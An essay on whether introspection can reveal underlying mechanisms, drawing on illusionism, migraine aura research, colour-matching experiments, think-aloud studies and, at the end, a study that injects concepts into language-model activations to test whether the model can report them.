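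The philosopher David Papineau agrees with Chalmers that explaining why consciousness puzzles people is the key to a satisfactory account of it. On his explanation, imagining how pain feels gives someone something like a faint pain, while thinking about the corresponding neurons doesn't. The scientific description can therefore easily seem to leave the pain out, only because it doesn't make her feel any. Sundström argues in *Is the Mystery an Illusion?* that this explanation is incorrect, because people may remain puzzled even when it predicts that they shouldn't be.

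The puzzlement may not come from introspection at all. According to Northeastern University, the psychologist Iris Berent thinks it comes from "intuitive dualism", a natural bias towards perceiving minds as separate from bodies. If Berent is right, someone who says "my pain doesn't seem physical" may partly be expressing an assumption they held before they attended to their pain.

### Illusionism

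Most materialists say that introspection leaves out the physical nature of experience. Some also say that it adds something that isn't there. The philosopher Derk Pereboom suggests that introspection may represent experiences as having qualities they lack. Tartaglia (2013), in *Conceptualizing physical consciousness*, defends a version of this view and attributes the error to our concepts, which he thinks people inherited from centuries of dualism. Ancient communities thought of the sun as a god, and their successors dropped that idea but continued to think about the sun. Tartaglia thinks we can similarly give up the idea of a special inner quality of redness and still think about experiences of red.

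Keith Frankish calls this kind of view "illusionism". He accepts that people see, hear and suffer injuries, and that their brains respond in complicated ways. But he denies that experiences have the private qualities they seem to have, which no physical description appears to capture. On his view, science has to explain why people are so convinced that these qualities exist. This extends Place's diagnosis of the green after-image to experience in general.

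The main objection is that an illusion is itself an experience. A traveller who sees a mirage is wrong about the water, but she does have an experience of water. Similarly, if it seems to a man that his tooth hurts, then it hurts. According to the objection, what we mean by a conscious experience is just how things seem to the person having it.

Illusionists reply that "seems" has another meaning. When a sum seems correct to someone, they are only inclined to believe that it is. On the illusionists' view, experiences seem to have special qualities because people's brains represent them as having such qualities, and this representation needs no special quality of its own. That removes the contradiction, but the view is still hard to believe. The man with toothache is likely to think he has more than an inclination to believe something about himself. The illusionist will say that this conviction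 is part of what needs explaining.

Chalmers, in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, says that if he were a materialist, he would be an illusionist. He rejects illusionism because he thinks consciousness is real. But he agrees that everyone shares the scientific task of explaining why people say and believe that consciousness is hard to explain. These judgements are part of human behaviour, so it should be possible in principle to find the neural or computational mechanisms that produce them.

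### From the mechanism to the seeming

An explanation of this kind starts with a mechanism and shows how things would seem to a person who had it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a simple example in 2008. Workers in an imaginary factory sort objects into "bleggs", which are blue, egg-shaped and furry, glow in the dark and contain vanadium, and "rubes", which are red, cubic and smooth, don't glow and contain palladium. A network could learn these patterns by linking every property to every other, which takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links for *n* properties, or 10 for these five. Linking each property to one central unit that stands for "blegg or rube" takes only five.

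Suppose a worker finds a furry blue egg that glows but contains palladium. She knows all five of its properties, so there is nothing left to find out. But if her brain uses a central unit, the unit may still not have settled into either state, and she will feel that there is a further question of whether the object is *really* a blegg. Yudkowsky thinks this feeling keeps some philosophical disputes going. People who know Pluto's size and orbit can still argue about whether it is a planet, as though a fact about it were missing.

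The example explains how someone could feel that a question remains when none does. It doesn't show that people's brains have such a central unit. If the only evidence for the unit were the feeling it is meant to explain, we would again be inferring a mechanism from how things seem. Other designs could produce the same feeling, so psychologists would need separate evidence of how people sort objects into categories.

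Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, applies the same method to awareness. He claims that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, can work on only one main thought at a time. Someone can think about calling the plumber or going to the zoo, but not both at once. Byrnes also holds that the brain learns to predict whatever it deals with, including its own activity, by building simplified models. In its model of itself, this limit appears as a sort of container, "awareness", which can hold any thought but only one at a time.

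The model is accurate in some ways and inaccurate in others. If Byrnes is right about the cortex, "the plumber is on my mind" correctly describes what the cortex is doing, though it mentions no cells. But people also think of awareness as a continuous stream with a definite content at each instant. Suppose someone takes 0.4 seconds to say "smile". The listener's brain at first considers several words and settles on "smile" only later, yet she remembers hearing the beginning of "smile" from the start. As in the illusion of the spot that changes colour, the sequence she remembers differs from the sequence in which her brain worked out the word. The simplified model treats the two sequences as one, which does no harm in ordinary life because they differ only over fractions of a second.

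### When does an explanation undermine a belief?

A physical explanation of why someone believes something doesn't by itself discredit the belief. Scientists can explain how light from a table reaches a person's eyes and leads her to believe that there is a table. This gives her no reason to doubt the belief, because the table is part of the explanation and she probably wouldn't have formed the belief without it. By contrast, the black cloth would make the woman on the stage look headless whether or not she had a head, so someone who learns about the cloth should stop treating how she looks as evidence of whether she has one. The cloth alone doesn't show that she has a head, since it could equally be covering a headless dummy, but he knows from other experience that women who sit upright on stages have heads.

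An explanation undermines a person's belief if it shows that she would have held it even if it were false, and she has no other grounds for it. Yudkowsky's worker loses her reason for thinking that there is a further fact about the blue egg, because the central unit would stay unsettled even if there were no such fact. Byrnes's account doesn't undermine a person's belief that she was thinking about the plumber, because the model normally produces that belief only when it is true. But it does undermine her confidence about what she was hearing in the first tenth of a second of "smile".

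We have to separate a man's belief that his tooth hurts from his belief that the pain is non-physical, though the two usually go together. A neural explanation of why he says his tooth hurts needn't cast doubt on whether it does, because the process that explains his report may be the pain itself, or may at least produce it. But suppose neurons alone also explain his belief that the pain is non-physical. They would then have produced this belief whether or not the pain had a non-physical side, so the belief would no longer be evidence for dualism. Dualism could still be true, and Kripke's argument would still need an answer.

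Chalmers thinks that even a complete explanation of this kind would not remove the problem of consciousness. He expects consciousness to be closely connected to the mechanisms that make people report it, so finding those mechanisms might help to explain consciousness without explaining it away. An illusionist expects the same discovery to leave nothing further to explain. They could agree about every neuron involved and still disagree, because the illusionist treats the man's belief that his toothache has a special quality as an error to account for, while Chalmers thinks the man knows about the quality by having it.

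## When has experience led to a correct account of a mechanism?

Several times in the last two centuries, people have used their own experience to infer a mechanism in the eye or brain that nobody could yet observe, and later measurements proved them right. Any such inference assumes a link between the experience and the mechanism. These cases are worth examining closely because the assumption was explicit and the measurements did not rely on anyone's experience.

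### A blind patch that moves

The American psychologist Karl Lashley often had migraine auras, visual disturbances that typically come before a headache. A small blind patch with a shimmering edge would appear near the centre of his gaze, then grow and drift outward. He drew its outline at timed intervals and published his analysis in 1941.

The patch took about 20 minutes to reach the outer edge of what he could see. Lashley assumed that it came from a disturbance moving across the map of the visual field in the primary visual cortex. Doctors had worked out this map from soldiers with head wounds, by comparing where the brain was damaged with where the soldier was blind. According to Bolay, Vuralli and Goadsby (2019), in *Aura and Head pain*, Lashley took the distance across this cortex to be 67 mm. The speed of the disturbance was therefore

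67 mm ÷ 20 min ≈ 3.4 mm per minute,

or roughly 3 mm a minute.

The map is distorted, because the centre of gaze takes up far more cortex than the edges do. Jonathan Horton and William Hoyt estimated in 1991 that, at *E* degrees from the centre, one degree of the visual field occupies about 17.3/(*E* + 0.75) mm. A disturbance moving at a steady 3 mm a minute should therefore push the blind patch outward at

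3(*E* + 0.75)/17.3 degrees per minute.

That is about 0.3 degrees a minute when the patch is one degree from the centre and 3.6 when it is 20 degrees away. The patch should therefore seem to speed up about twelvefold, although nothing in the brain accelerates. People who draw their auras do find that the edge moves faster as it travels outward. Anyone who expected the process to have the same form as the experience would have wrongly concluded that the process speeds up too.

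The drawings reveal more than the speed of the disturbance. *Migraine Aura* uses them to estimate that its front was about 35 mm long and passed over some 2,100 square millimetres in 20 minutes, less than 2 per cent of the surface of one hemisphere. Other details are ambiguous. *Predicted Selective Increase of Cortical Magnification Due to Cortical Folding* points out that two different patterns of cortical activity could explain the same blind patch in Lashley's drawings. A notch in the patch might mean that the disturbance was narrow there, or that the map was stretched.

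### From rabbits to a basketball player

In 1944, the Brazilian physiologist Aristides Leão was studying epilepsy in rabbits when he unexpectedly saw a wave of electrical silence spread slowly across the cortex, as *From Cortical Spreading Depression to CGRP* recounts. Physiologists now call this cortical spreading depression. According to *Migraine Visual Aura and Cortical Spreading Depression*, the wave travels at 2 to 5 mm a minute, a range that includes Lashley's figure. The physiologist Bernice Grafstein later found that a brief burst of intense activity precedes the silence. *Aura Mapping* suggests that this burst might explain the bright parts of an aura, such as the shimmering edge.

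Leão proposed that his wave caused the aura, but *The mysterious link between migraine aura and migraine headache* says few people took much notice until the 1980s. Most doctors thought the blood vessels supplying the visual cortex tightened, causing the aura, and then widened, causing the headache. *From “Transient Hemiopsia” to Migraine Aura* describes this as the most widely held explanation for more than 100 years. A tightened vessel could cause blindness, but it is less clear why the blindness should spread across the visual field at such a regular pace.

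Hadjikhani, Sanchez del Rio and colleagues (2001), in *Mechanisms of migraine aura revealed by functional MRI in human visual cortex*, observed the process in people. Auras are hard to catch in a scanner, but one of their three patients knew that exercise could bring on his migraines. He played basketball for about 80 minutes, then lay in the scanner looking at a flickering checkerboard and squeezed a bulb when the aura began. The scanner measured changes in blood oxygen, which indirectly reflect the activity of neurons. The signal in his visual cortex first rose, then fell, and the response to the checkerboard weakened. These changes spread at 3.5 ± 1.1 mm a minute from the part of the cortex that represents the centre of gaze towards the parts that represent the edges of the visual field. On another day, when he played basketball but got no migraine, the scans looked normal.

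The changes also did not fit the territory of any known artery or vein, which counts against the older theory. Lashley was right about the speed but only partly right about the location, since the changes began in an area called V3A and only later reached the primary visual cortex, where he had placed the disturbance.

A scanner that measures blood oxygen can't show directly that neurons have fallen silent. In 2019, Bolay and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet detected the electrical silence during a migraine aura. Then a 32-year-old woman had a typical migraine with aura while she had electrodes implanted in her brain to prepare for possible epilepsy surgery. In *Mapping the migraine*, McLeod, Josephson and colleagues (2025) report that electrical activity fell first at the back of her left hemisphere and that the suppression moved forward at 3 mm a minute, while she saw a shimmering blind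 patch at the upper right. She is only one patient, and she also had epilepsy. Ten scalp recordings during auras, described in *Signatures of migraine aura in high density EEG*, showed no unequivocal sign of this spreading suppression, though the skull may blur the signal too much.

Some researchers still doubt that the wave in people is the same as the wave in rabbits. Bolay and colleagues object that the wave mostly silences neurons, whereas most auras include flashes or other sensations. The burst of activity at the wave's front lasts only two to four seconds, which may be too short for anyone to notice. They also say that symptoms develop gradually in only about 30 per cent of patients, so Lashley's aura may not be typical. These objections concern what the wave is and how many migraines it explains, whereas Lashley had claimed only that a disturbance crossed his visual cortex at a certain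 speed.

### Three knobs for any colour

In a colour-matching experiment, a test light fills one half of a disc and a mixture of red, green and blue lights fills the other. The observer turns three knobs, one for each coloured light, until the halves look the same. Three lights are enough for people with normal colour vision to match any test light, although they sometimes have to move one of the three to the test side. Two lights are not enough. Lights that match can be physically different. For example, a yellow light of a single wavelength can look exactly like a mixture of red and green.

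Thomas Young, an English doctor and physicist, suggested in an 1801 lecture that the eye has three kinds of receptor. He reasoned that no point on the retina had room for a separate receptor for every colour. In the 1850s, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell measured people's colour matches precisely, and Hermann von Helmholtz developed Young's idea into a full theory.

The linking assumption is that two lights look the same when they affect each kind of receptor equally. A receptor absorbs some wavelengths more readily than others, but its response depends only on how much light it absorbs. It therefore responds in the same way to a dim light that it absorbs well and a bright light that it absorbs badly. Suppose the test light produces responses *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃ in three kinds of receptor, and one unit of the red light produces *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃, with *g* and *b* for the green and blue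 lights. The observer has to find knob settings *R*, *G* and *B* such that

*t*₁ = *Rr*₁ + *Gg*₁ + *Bb*₁

*t*₂ = *Rr*₂ + *Gg*₂ + *Bb*₂

*t*₃ = *Rr*₃ + *Gg*₃ + *Bb*₃.

Three equations with three unknowns have exactly one solution, provided that no mixture of two of the coloured lights matches the third. If the solution for a knob is negative, the observer has to move that light to the test side. An eye with two kinds of receptor would need only two knobs, as some colour-blind people do, and an eye with four kinds would usually need four.

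Needing only three knobs doesn't prove that the eye has only three kinds of receptor, because signals from four kinds could merge into three on the way to the brain. But staring at a red surface makes some receptors less sensitive than others, and when the person looks back at the disc, both halves have changed colour and usually still match. If the halves had matched only because different receptor signals happened to add up to the same total, weakening some of those signals would have broken the match. The matches must therefore depend on what the receptors themselves absorb.

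In 1964, two American teams shone tiny beams of light through single cones, the receptors we use in daylight, from human and monkey retinas. They found three kinds. Later measurements put the wavelengths they absorb best at about 420, 530 and 560 nanometres. (The eye also has rods, but these work mainly in dim light and hardly affect matches at the centre of gaze.)

Colour matching gave the right number of receptors but could not by itself show what each was sensitive to. If two lights produce equal responses in all three kinds of cone, they also produce equal sums and differences of those responses, so many different sets of three receptors would predict the same matches. Researchers narrowed the possibilities by testing colour-blind people, whom they assumed to lack one of the three receptors. The cone that people often call "red" absorbs yellowish-green light best, which people could not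 have learned just by looking at red things.

### Why a match is better evidence than a description

Someone who says that a light looks "greenish yellow" may use these words differently from other people. To infer something about her eyes from this description, a researcher needs to know how she learned the words and where she draws the line between yellow and green. The researcher doesn't need to know this if she instead adjusts a mixture of lights until it matches the test light, because two people who disagree about what to call the test light can still choose the same mixture.

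The researcher can also check a match. If the observer really can't distinguish the two lights, she will do no better than chance when he shows her one and asks which it is. Nobody can check in this way whether a light looks greenish to her.

In 1960, the physiologist Giles Brindley argued that judgements of sameness are much easier to connect with physiology than descriptions of how things look. If two lights cause identical signals to leave the eye, the brain can't tell them apart. So if an observer reliably tells two lights apart, her eye must be responding to them differently. This holds whatever either light looks like to her.

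The inference is less secure when an observer can't tell two lights apart, because the difference might have been lost anywhere between the retina and her judgement. That is why the evidence from staring at a red surface was needed. A match still shows that the difference was lost somewhere, which a description of one light doesn't.

### Why nothing looks reddish green

Counting the colours that look pure would have given the wrong number of receptors. Red, green, yellow and blue can each look unmixed, whereas orange looks both reddish and yellowish. The German physiologist Ewald Hering thought this was a serious problem for Young and Helmholtz's theory. In the 1870s he also noticed that some combinations never seem to occur. Purple is a reddish blue, but nothing looks reddish green or yellowish blue.

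Not noticing something can be poor evidence that it is absent, as with the audience who see no head on the stage. But people easily notice that orange is reddish yellow, so they would probably have noticed a reddish green if they had seen one.

Hering assumed that two colours exclude each other in experience because they are opposite states of one process, which can't be in both states at once. He therefore predicted a red–green process, a yellow–blue process and a black–white process. In the 1950s, Leo Hurvich and Dorothea Jameson measured the opposition by asking people to add green light to a reddish light until it looked neither reddish nor greenish. The green light cancelled the red, which is a fact about how lights combine and doesn't depend on the phrase "reddish green" sounding strange. Participants had to say when a quality had disappeared, which is simpler than describing a colour.

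Physiologists found opponent cells at about the same time. Gunnar Svaetichin recorded opposite responses to different wavelengths in fish retinas. In the 1960s, Russell De Valois and his colleagues studied the relay station between the eye and the cortex in monkeys, and found cells there that fired more in response to some wavelengths and less in response to others. Young and Hering had each correctly described a different stage of the same system.

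Hering was wrong about which colours the cells would oppose. In 1984, Andrew Derrington, John Krauskopf and Peter Lennie showed that most colour-sensitive cells in the monkey's relay station compare the cones in one of two ways. If *L*, *M* and *S* are the responses of the cones for long, medium and short wavelengths, the cells calculate roughly

*L* − *M* and *S* − (*L* + *M*).

The first comparison runs from a pinkish red to a blue-green, and the second from violet to a yellowish green. Neither matches pure red and green or yellow and blue. Later stages in the brain presumably recombine these signals. Some researchers have reported cells in the cortex that prefer the pure colours, but others dispute this.

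Hering's starting observation, that no colour looks both red and green, may have exceptions. In 1983, Hewitt Crane and Thomas Piantanida used an eye tracker to keep the border between a red stripe and a green stripe at a fixed place on the retina. The border faded, and some observers said they saw a colour that was red and green at once. Others who have tried similar experiments report only a muddy colour in between. If people can see reddish green, Hering's opponent model is only an approximation.

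I would call this a partial success. Because no colour looks reddish green, Hering expected opponent cells long before anyone could record from them, but he wrongly assumed that the colours they opposed would be the ones that look pure.

### Saying thoughts aloud

Researchers have learned about vision from migraine auras and colour matches. To learn how people solve problems, psychologists often ask them to say what they are thinking as they work. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) explained when such reports should be accurate. They assumed that a person can report the information she is attending to, which is briefly held in short-term memory, and that this information also guides her next step.

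Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in her head can therefore say "315" on the way to 765, because she has to hold the product of 7 and 45 in mind. Someone who adds 3 and 4 can report only the answer, because she retrieves it directly. The same applies to recognizing a face, and to any skill that practice has made automatic. From this, Ericsson and Simon derived several conditions for a valid report:

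- The person was attending to the information.
- She reports it while she is working or immediately afterwards.
- The information is already in words, or she can easily put it into words.
- She says what she is thinking, without having to explain it or describe her methods in general.

An unprompted report is also better evidence than an answer to a leading question. A person who says "Yes" when a researcher asks whether she had a certain subgoal might be guessing. If she mentions the subgoal herself while working, that is hard to explain unless she was using it.

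Most of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson collected did not meet these conditions. Some of them asked people why they had behaved differently from another group, but people can't remember comparing themselves with a group they never met. Ericsson and Simon also point out a neglected detail of Maier's experiment with the two cords. The people who failed to mention his hint said the solution came to them in a single step, while everyone who described more than one step mentioned the hint.

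People can forget the steps that led to a sudden idea by the time someone asks about it. In a 1937 study by Helen Durkin, people thought aloud while solving block puzzles. Some felt that an insight had come from nowhere, but their recorded words showed the steps that had led to it.

Reports often match behaviour closely when people give them as they act. In one experiment, people stated the rule they were following each time they sorted a card. Don Dulany and Daniel O'Connell reanalysed the results and found that people had put the card where their rule implied on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. But a person who has just announced a rule may feel obliged to follow it, so this agreement doesn't prove that the rule would have guided her if she hadn't stated it.

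### Eighty digits

A better test is to use the report to predict something the person can't bring about by trying to be consistent. In the late 1970s, Ericsson and his colleague Bill Chase set out to observe someone improving his memory for digits, using the think-aloud method from Ericsson's dissertation. Ericsson recalls in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* that they recruited Steve Faloon, a fairly typical student who could at first repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. After more than 200 hours of practice, he could repeat about 80.

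Faloon was a keen runner, and he said he was turning groups of digits into running times. He might remember 3492, for example, as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the record for the mile at the time. If he was doing this, he should have done badly on lists without plausible times. When Ericsson and Chase gave him such lists, his performance fell almost to its starting level. When they gave him lists made entirely of possible times, he did better than usual. Faloon presumably wanted to do well on both kinds of list, so the difference is good evidence that his reports were correct.

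### Does thinking aloud change the thinking?

Even an accurate report could mislead a researcher, because talking might change how a person thinks. Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best tested this in 2011 by combining 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke while working with people who worked silently. Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03), but people who had to describe or explain their thinking did better than those who worked silently. Both kinds of speaking tended to slow people down.

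People perform better when they explain themselves. This is useful for teachers, but it creates a problem for researchers, who end up studying thoughts that their own question produced. The result supports Ericsson and Simon's distinction between voicing thoughts and explaining them. It doesn't show that what people say is true or complete, since someone could perform just as well while saying misleading things.

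An average near zero can also hide effects in particular tasks. In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) had 24 students do four tasks. Thinking aloud lowered accuracy at adding three-digit numbers by 14 percentage points and raised accuracy at choosing between two gambles by 20 points. It made no reliable difference to anagrams or to puzzles with visual patterns. Ericsson and Simon's theory allowed for an effect on the addition, which puts a heavy load on memory, but not on the gambles. Each figure comes from only six students, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain. Russo and colleagues concluded that researchers should check for such effects each time rather than rely on a theory to rule them out.

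### What the successes have in common

In each of the successes, people reported something simple. Lashley noted where his blind patch was, Maxwell's observers said when two lights looked the same, and Faloon said what he was thinking at that moment. None of them had to say what was causing the experience. Hering's account went wrong where it relied on a harder judgement, about which colours look pure. Similarly, participants in the study by Morris and colleagues were better at reporting which things they had cared about than how they had combined them.

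Linking the experience to a mechanism also required knowledge from other sources. Lashley couldn't have calculated a speed without the map from wounded soldiers, and the argument from colour matching depends on how receptors absorb light. The researchers inferred only a speed, a number of receptors or the use of running times, not what the mechanism was made of. Lashley would have calculated the same 3 mm a minute whether the disturbance was a change in blood flow or a wave of silent neurons.

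Lashley had a low opinion of introspection, writing in 1923 that it "may make the preliminary survey" but that objective measurement has to follow. His own work on the aura fits this description, since his drawings suggested a speed that others later measured. But his view is too harsh as a general rule. Judgements that two lights look the same are so consistent that engineers still use them to design screens, and no measurement of cones could replace them for determining which lights people can tell apart.

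These cases don't show how often such inferences succeed, because people remember the ones that worked. Many that failed looked just as convincing, including the inference from a tired mind to a lack of glucose. Even Lashley had no independent measurement of the wave when he published his calculation.

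## How can a new inference of this kind be tested?

When a migraine aura begins, a person can cover one eye and then the other. If the blind patch is there both times, the cause is unlikely to be in one eye, and Lashley's idea that it lies in the brain becomes more plausible. A researcher can test any inference from a feeling to a mechanism in a similar way, by asking whether a rival mechanism would have produced the same feeling. If it would, the feeling gives no reason to prefer one mechanism to the other.

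An experience usually supports an inference to some degree, which a likelihood ratio can express. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman feels hungry on 80 per cent of the occasions when her body is short of energy and on 40 per cent of other occasions. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 40, or 2.

Out of 100 occasions, her body is short of energy on 20, and she is hungry on 16 of them. It is not short on the other 80, and she is hungry on 32 of those. She is therefore hungry 48 times in all, and her body is short of energy on 16 of the 48. Her hunger raises the probability of a shortage from 20 to 33 per cent, so if she inferred a shortage every time she felt hungry, she would be wrong two times out of three. The calculation is quicker with odds:

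odds after the feeling = odds before the feeling × likelihood ratio.

The odds of a shortage start at 1 to 4, and multiplying by 2 makes them 1 to 2.

Now suppose she is hungry on 80 per cent of occasions whether or not her body is short of energy. The ratio is 1, so the probability of a shortage stays at 20 per cent when she feels hungry. Even hunger so intense that she can think of nothing else is evidence of a shortage only if such hunger is more common when her body is short of energy.

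The ratio also depends on what else she knows, such as how long ago she last ate. Asking herself again doesn't strengthen the case, because someone who is hungry at one o'clock will almost certainly still be hungry at five past, with or without a shortage. So she can't multiply 2 by 2 to get a ratio of 4.

### Is the report right about the experience?

These figures assume that she is always right about whether she feels hungry. If one in ten of her answers is wrong, at random, she says she is hungry on 74 per cent of the occasions when her body is short of energy and on 42 per cent of the rest, and the ratio drops from 2 to about 1.8. Random mistakes like these only weaken the evidence, but a systematic mistake can make it look stronger than it is. If she remembers skipping lunch and concludes that she must be hungry, her reports will seem to reflect the state of her body when they are based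 on her memory.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that people are often badly wrong about their own current experience, even when they attend to it carefully. Many people believe, for example, that they see a wide scene clearly all at once. He asks them to try a demonstration of Dennett's, in which a person picks a playing card without looking at it, stares straight ahead, and slowly brings the card in from the side at arm's length. The card has to come surprisingly close to the centre of her view before she can identify it. Strictly, this shows how little detail she can pick out at the edge of her vision, so she could still insist that the edge *looks* clear. But Schwitzgebel finds that most people who try it change their minds about how things had looked.

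In 1942, about 71 per cent of a group of American students said that they rarely or never saw colours in their dreams. When Schwitzgebel gave the same questionnaire to students in 2001, only about 18 per cent said so. He suspects that black-and-white films changed what people said about their dreams rather than the dreams themselves, because dreams are hard to remember and people describe them by comparison with films. If he is right, many of the students in one or both surveys were wrong about something they had experienced for years.

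The psychologist Russell Hurlburt accepts that people are often wrong about their experience in general, but thinks they can describe single moments well if researchers ask in the right way. In his method, a person wears a beeper that goes off at random several times a day. At each beep, she notes what she was experiencing just before it. Within a day, an interviewer goes through each moment with her, trying not to suggest answers. Hurlburt treats the first day or so as practice. In a study of 30 students, he and Christopher Heavey found silent speech in about a quarter of the sampled moments, though the proportion varied widely between students. Hurlburt says people who feel sure they think in words are often surprised by how few words their samples contain.

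The beeper leaves less time for forgetting and makes it harder to answer from a general theory of oneself. The report can still be wrong, because the person has to describe the moment, and an hour of questions could lead her to add details. Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel interviewed a young woman together about her samples and published their arguments as a book. They agreed on much of what she had said but still disagreed about how much of it to believe.

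Hurlburt and colleagues later tried the method with five people in a brain scanner. When the volunteers silently repeated words on instruction, activity fell in a region that processes sound. When a beep happened to sound while they were speaking silently of their own accord, activity there rose. With so few people, these results are only preliminary evidence that the reports picked out a real kind of event, and that silent speech produced on instruction may differ from the silent speech of ordinary life.

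### What does the feeling vary with?

A man who gets headaches on Saturday mornings may conclude that the strain of the working week causes them. He can begin to test this by writing down when the headaches come and what else is different on those days. Suppose he finds that he gets up later on Saturdays and has his first coffee three hours later than usual. Going without caffeine can give regular coffee drinkers a headache, so his record fits both explanations, and he can't choose between them by examining the pain more closely.

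He needs occasions when one possible cause is present without the other. Otherwise, even a long record can mislead him, as it could mislead someone who studied breathlessness only where oxygen falls and carbon dioxide rises together. The man could have coffee at his weekday hour on some Saturdays. Better still, his wife could make him an early cup every Saturday, tossing a coin to choose ordinary or decaffeinated and not telling him which. If the headaches come mainly after decaffeinated coffee, caffeine probably has something to do with them, and his expectations can't explain the difference.

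Psychologists at Cornell University used this approach in 1944 to settle an old question about blindness. Many blind people can tell that they are approaching a wall before they touch it. Some felt this as a light pressure on the face, and people called the ability "facial vision". The natural inference was that the skin was detecting air currents or something similar. Michael Supa, who was blind himself, Milton Cotzin and Karl Dallenbach asked two blind people and two blindfolded sighted people to walk towards an obstacle and say when they noticed it. They could still do this when the researchers covered their faces with thick felt, but they walked into the obstacle when the researchers blocked their ears instead.

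They had been hearing the echoes of their own footsteps. In a further experiment, they sat in another room, where no pressure from the obstacle could reach their skin, and listened through headphones while an experimenter walked towards the obstacle with a microphone. They could often tell when he was getting close.

The people who reported a pressure on the face may have been right about how it felt. But they could not tell from the feeling whether they had detected the wall with their skin or their ears, because it felt like pressure even when they detected it by ear. Covering their ears for a few minutes gave far better evidence of the mechanism than years of the experience.

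Changing a cause shows what it *can* do, but not necessarily what it did on a particular occasion. Pricking someone's finger with a pin will hurt, but that doesn't show that most sore fingers come from pins. If the man's headaches follow decaffeinated coffee, he has found one cause of his Saturday headaches, but a headache on Wednesday may have a different cause.

### Does the person know more than an observer?

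Psychologists often measure how well people sense their own hearts by asking them to count their heartbeats without taking their pulse, then comparing the count with a recording. A common formula is

score = 1 − |recorded beats − counted beats| ÷ recorded beats,

so a perfect count scores 1. Suppose a man's heart beats 45 times in 35 seconds. An observer who has never met him, but knows that a resting heart beats about 70 times a minute, would guess 41 and score 0.91. The man could get the same score in the same way, without having felt a single beat.

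As with people's reports about their choices, his score means little until we know how well an informed observer would do. In 1999, Sabine Windmann and colleagues separated feeling heartbeats from guessing their number by using patients' pacemakers to slow down or speed up their hearts. The patients' counts hardly changed. They seem to have relied mainly on what they believed about their heart rate. Since that belief was roughly right on an ordinary day, an ordinary test would have credited some of them with a good sense of their own hearts.

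This doesn't show that nobody feels their heart beating. People often do after running upstairs, and some can tell at rest whether a series of tones is in time with their heartbeat. General knowledge about heart rates wouldn't help them do that. A fair test needs questions like this, where knowledge and feeling would lead to different answers.

### Checking an instrument without a standard

Researchers can check people's reports of their heartbeats against a recording, but they can't record an experience this way. They can compare reports of hunger with glucose levels or the size of the next meal, but neither of these is the feeling. They could look for a pattern of brain activity that goes with hunger, but to find it they would have to scan people who say they are hungry, and so rely on the reports they wanted to check.

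Psychologists encountered this problem early in the twentieth century. In Würzburg, Oswald Külpe and his students gave people small intellectual tasks, such as deciding whether they understood a difficult saying, and asked what had gone through their minds. People often reported thoughts with no images or sensations. In Titchener's laboratory at Cornell, observers doing similar tasks found faint images and feelings of muscular tension. Titchener said that when he thought of "meaning", he saw the blue-grey tip of a scoop digging into something dark.

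Each side could explain the other's results. Titchener could say that the Germans had overlooked faint sensations, or had described what they were thinking about instead of the thinking itself. The Germans could say that the Americans had noticed images that accompanied a thought but played no part in it. Neither side had another method that could show which explanation was right. In 1913, John Watson complained that psychologists blamed the observer when a result failed to repeat, whereas physicists blamed the apparatus. He concluded that psychologists should give up introspection and study behaviour.

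The two laboratories may have disagreed less than they thought. In 1993, Christopher Monson and Hurlburt reexamined the published reports and argued that observers on both sides had described much the same experiences, but the professors had interpreted them differently. The observers may also really have differed, as people with and without mental imagery seem to. Neither possibility settles whether a thought can occur without an image. Hurlburt's volunteers often report such thoughts, and his critics still ask whether the volunteers have missed something faint.

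Physicists once faced a similar circular problem with thermometers, as the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature*. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they had to compare its height with the true temperature, which required a thermometer already known to be accurate. Early investigators started with only their sense of hot and cold. They trusted the first thermometers partly because the readings agreed with that sense in clear cases, and then used the thermometers to correct it. For example, if someone puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then both in lukewarm water, the lukewarm water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermometer gives one reading, and people came to trust that reading over what they felt.

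In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer without assuming that any of them was right, by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. At high temperatures, mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by several degrees, so they couldn't all be right. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he varied the density of the air inside them. The disagreement was enough to rule out mercury as a standard at those temperatures, though the close agreement among air thermometers didn't prove that they were accurate.

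We can test introspective reports in the same way. Colour matches pass, since the same person makes nearly the same match on different days and with different equipment. Reports about imageless thought failed, because the results differed between laboratories. But consistency is a weaker test of introspection than it was of thermometers, since everyone might make the same mistake, as most people seem to do about the edges of their vision. Physicists also later developed a theory of heat that explained why air thermometers work so well, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of experience.

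Spener proposes to avoid the circularity by looking at things people can do only if they judge their experience correctly. An optician who swaps lenses and asks "Is it clearer with this one, or this one?" relies on the customer to judge her experience correctly. If the finished glasses let her read small print that she couldn't read before, she was probably right about which lens made the letters look clearer. Nobody had to observe her experience from outside to check this. On this approach, people can learn which introspective judgements to trust, and in what conditions, by seeing which ones lead to success.

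This is a sensible way to begin, but success shows only that a judgement was good enough for the task. It may not show even this much if the person could have succeeded without introspecting, as a diner could by ordering her usual pizza out of habit. The optician's customer might have been judging the letters on the wall rather than her experience of them. Most of the judgements that philosophers argue about, such as whether thoughts can occur without images, don't seem to help with any task.

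### Planting a known state

Another way out of the circle would be to put a known state into someone's mind and see whether she reports it. Nobody can do this precisely in people, but researchers have begun to do it with language models, the programs behind chatbots. As a model produces text, its internal state consists of long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the activations of Anthropic's Claude models in response to requests such as "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the difference to a model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models never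 claimed to detect one. The injections also didn't make the model say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result.

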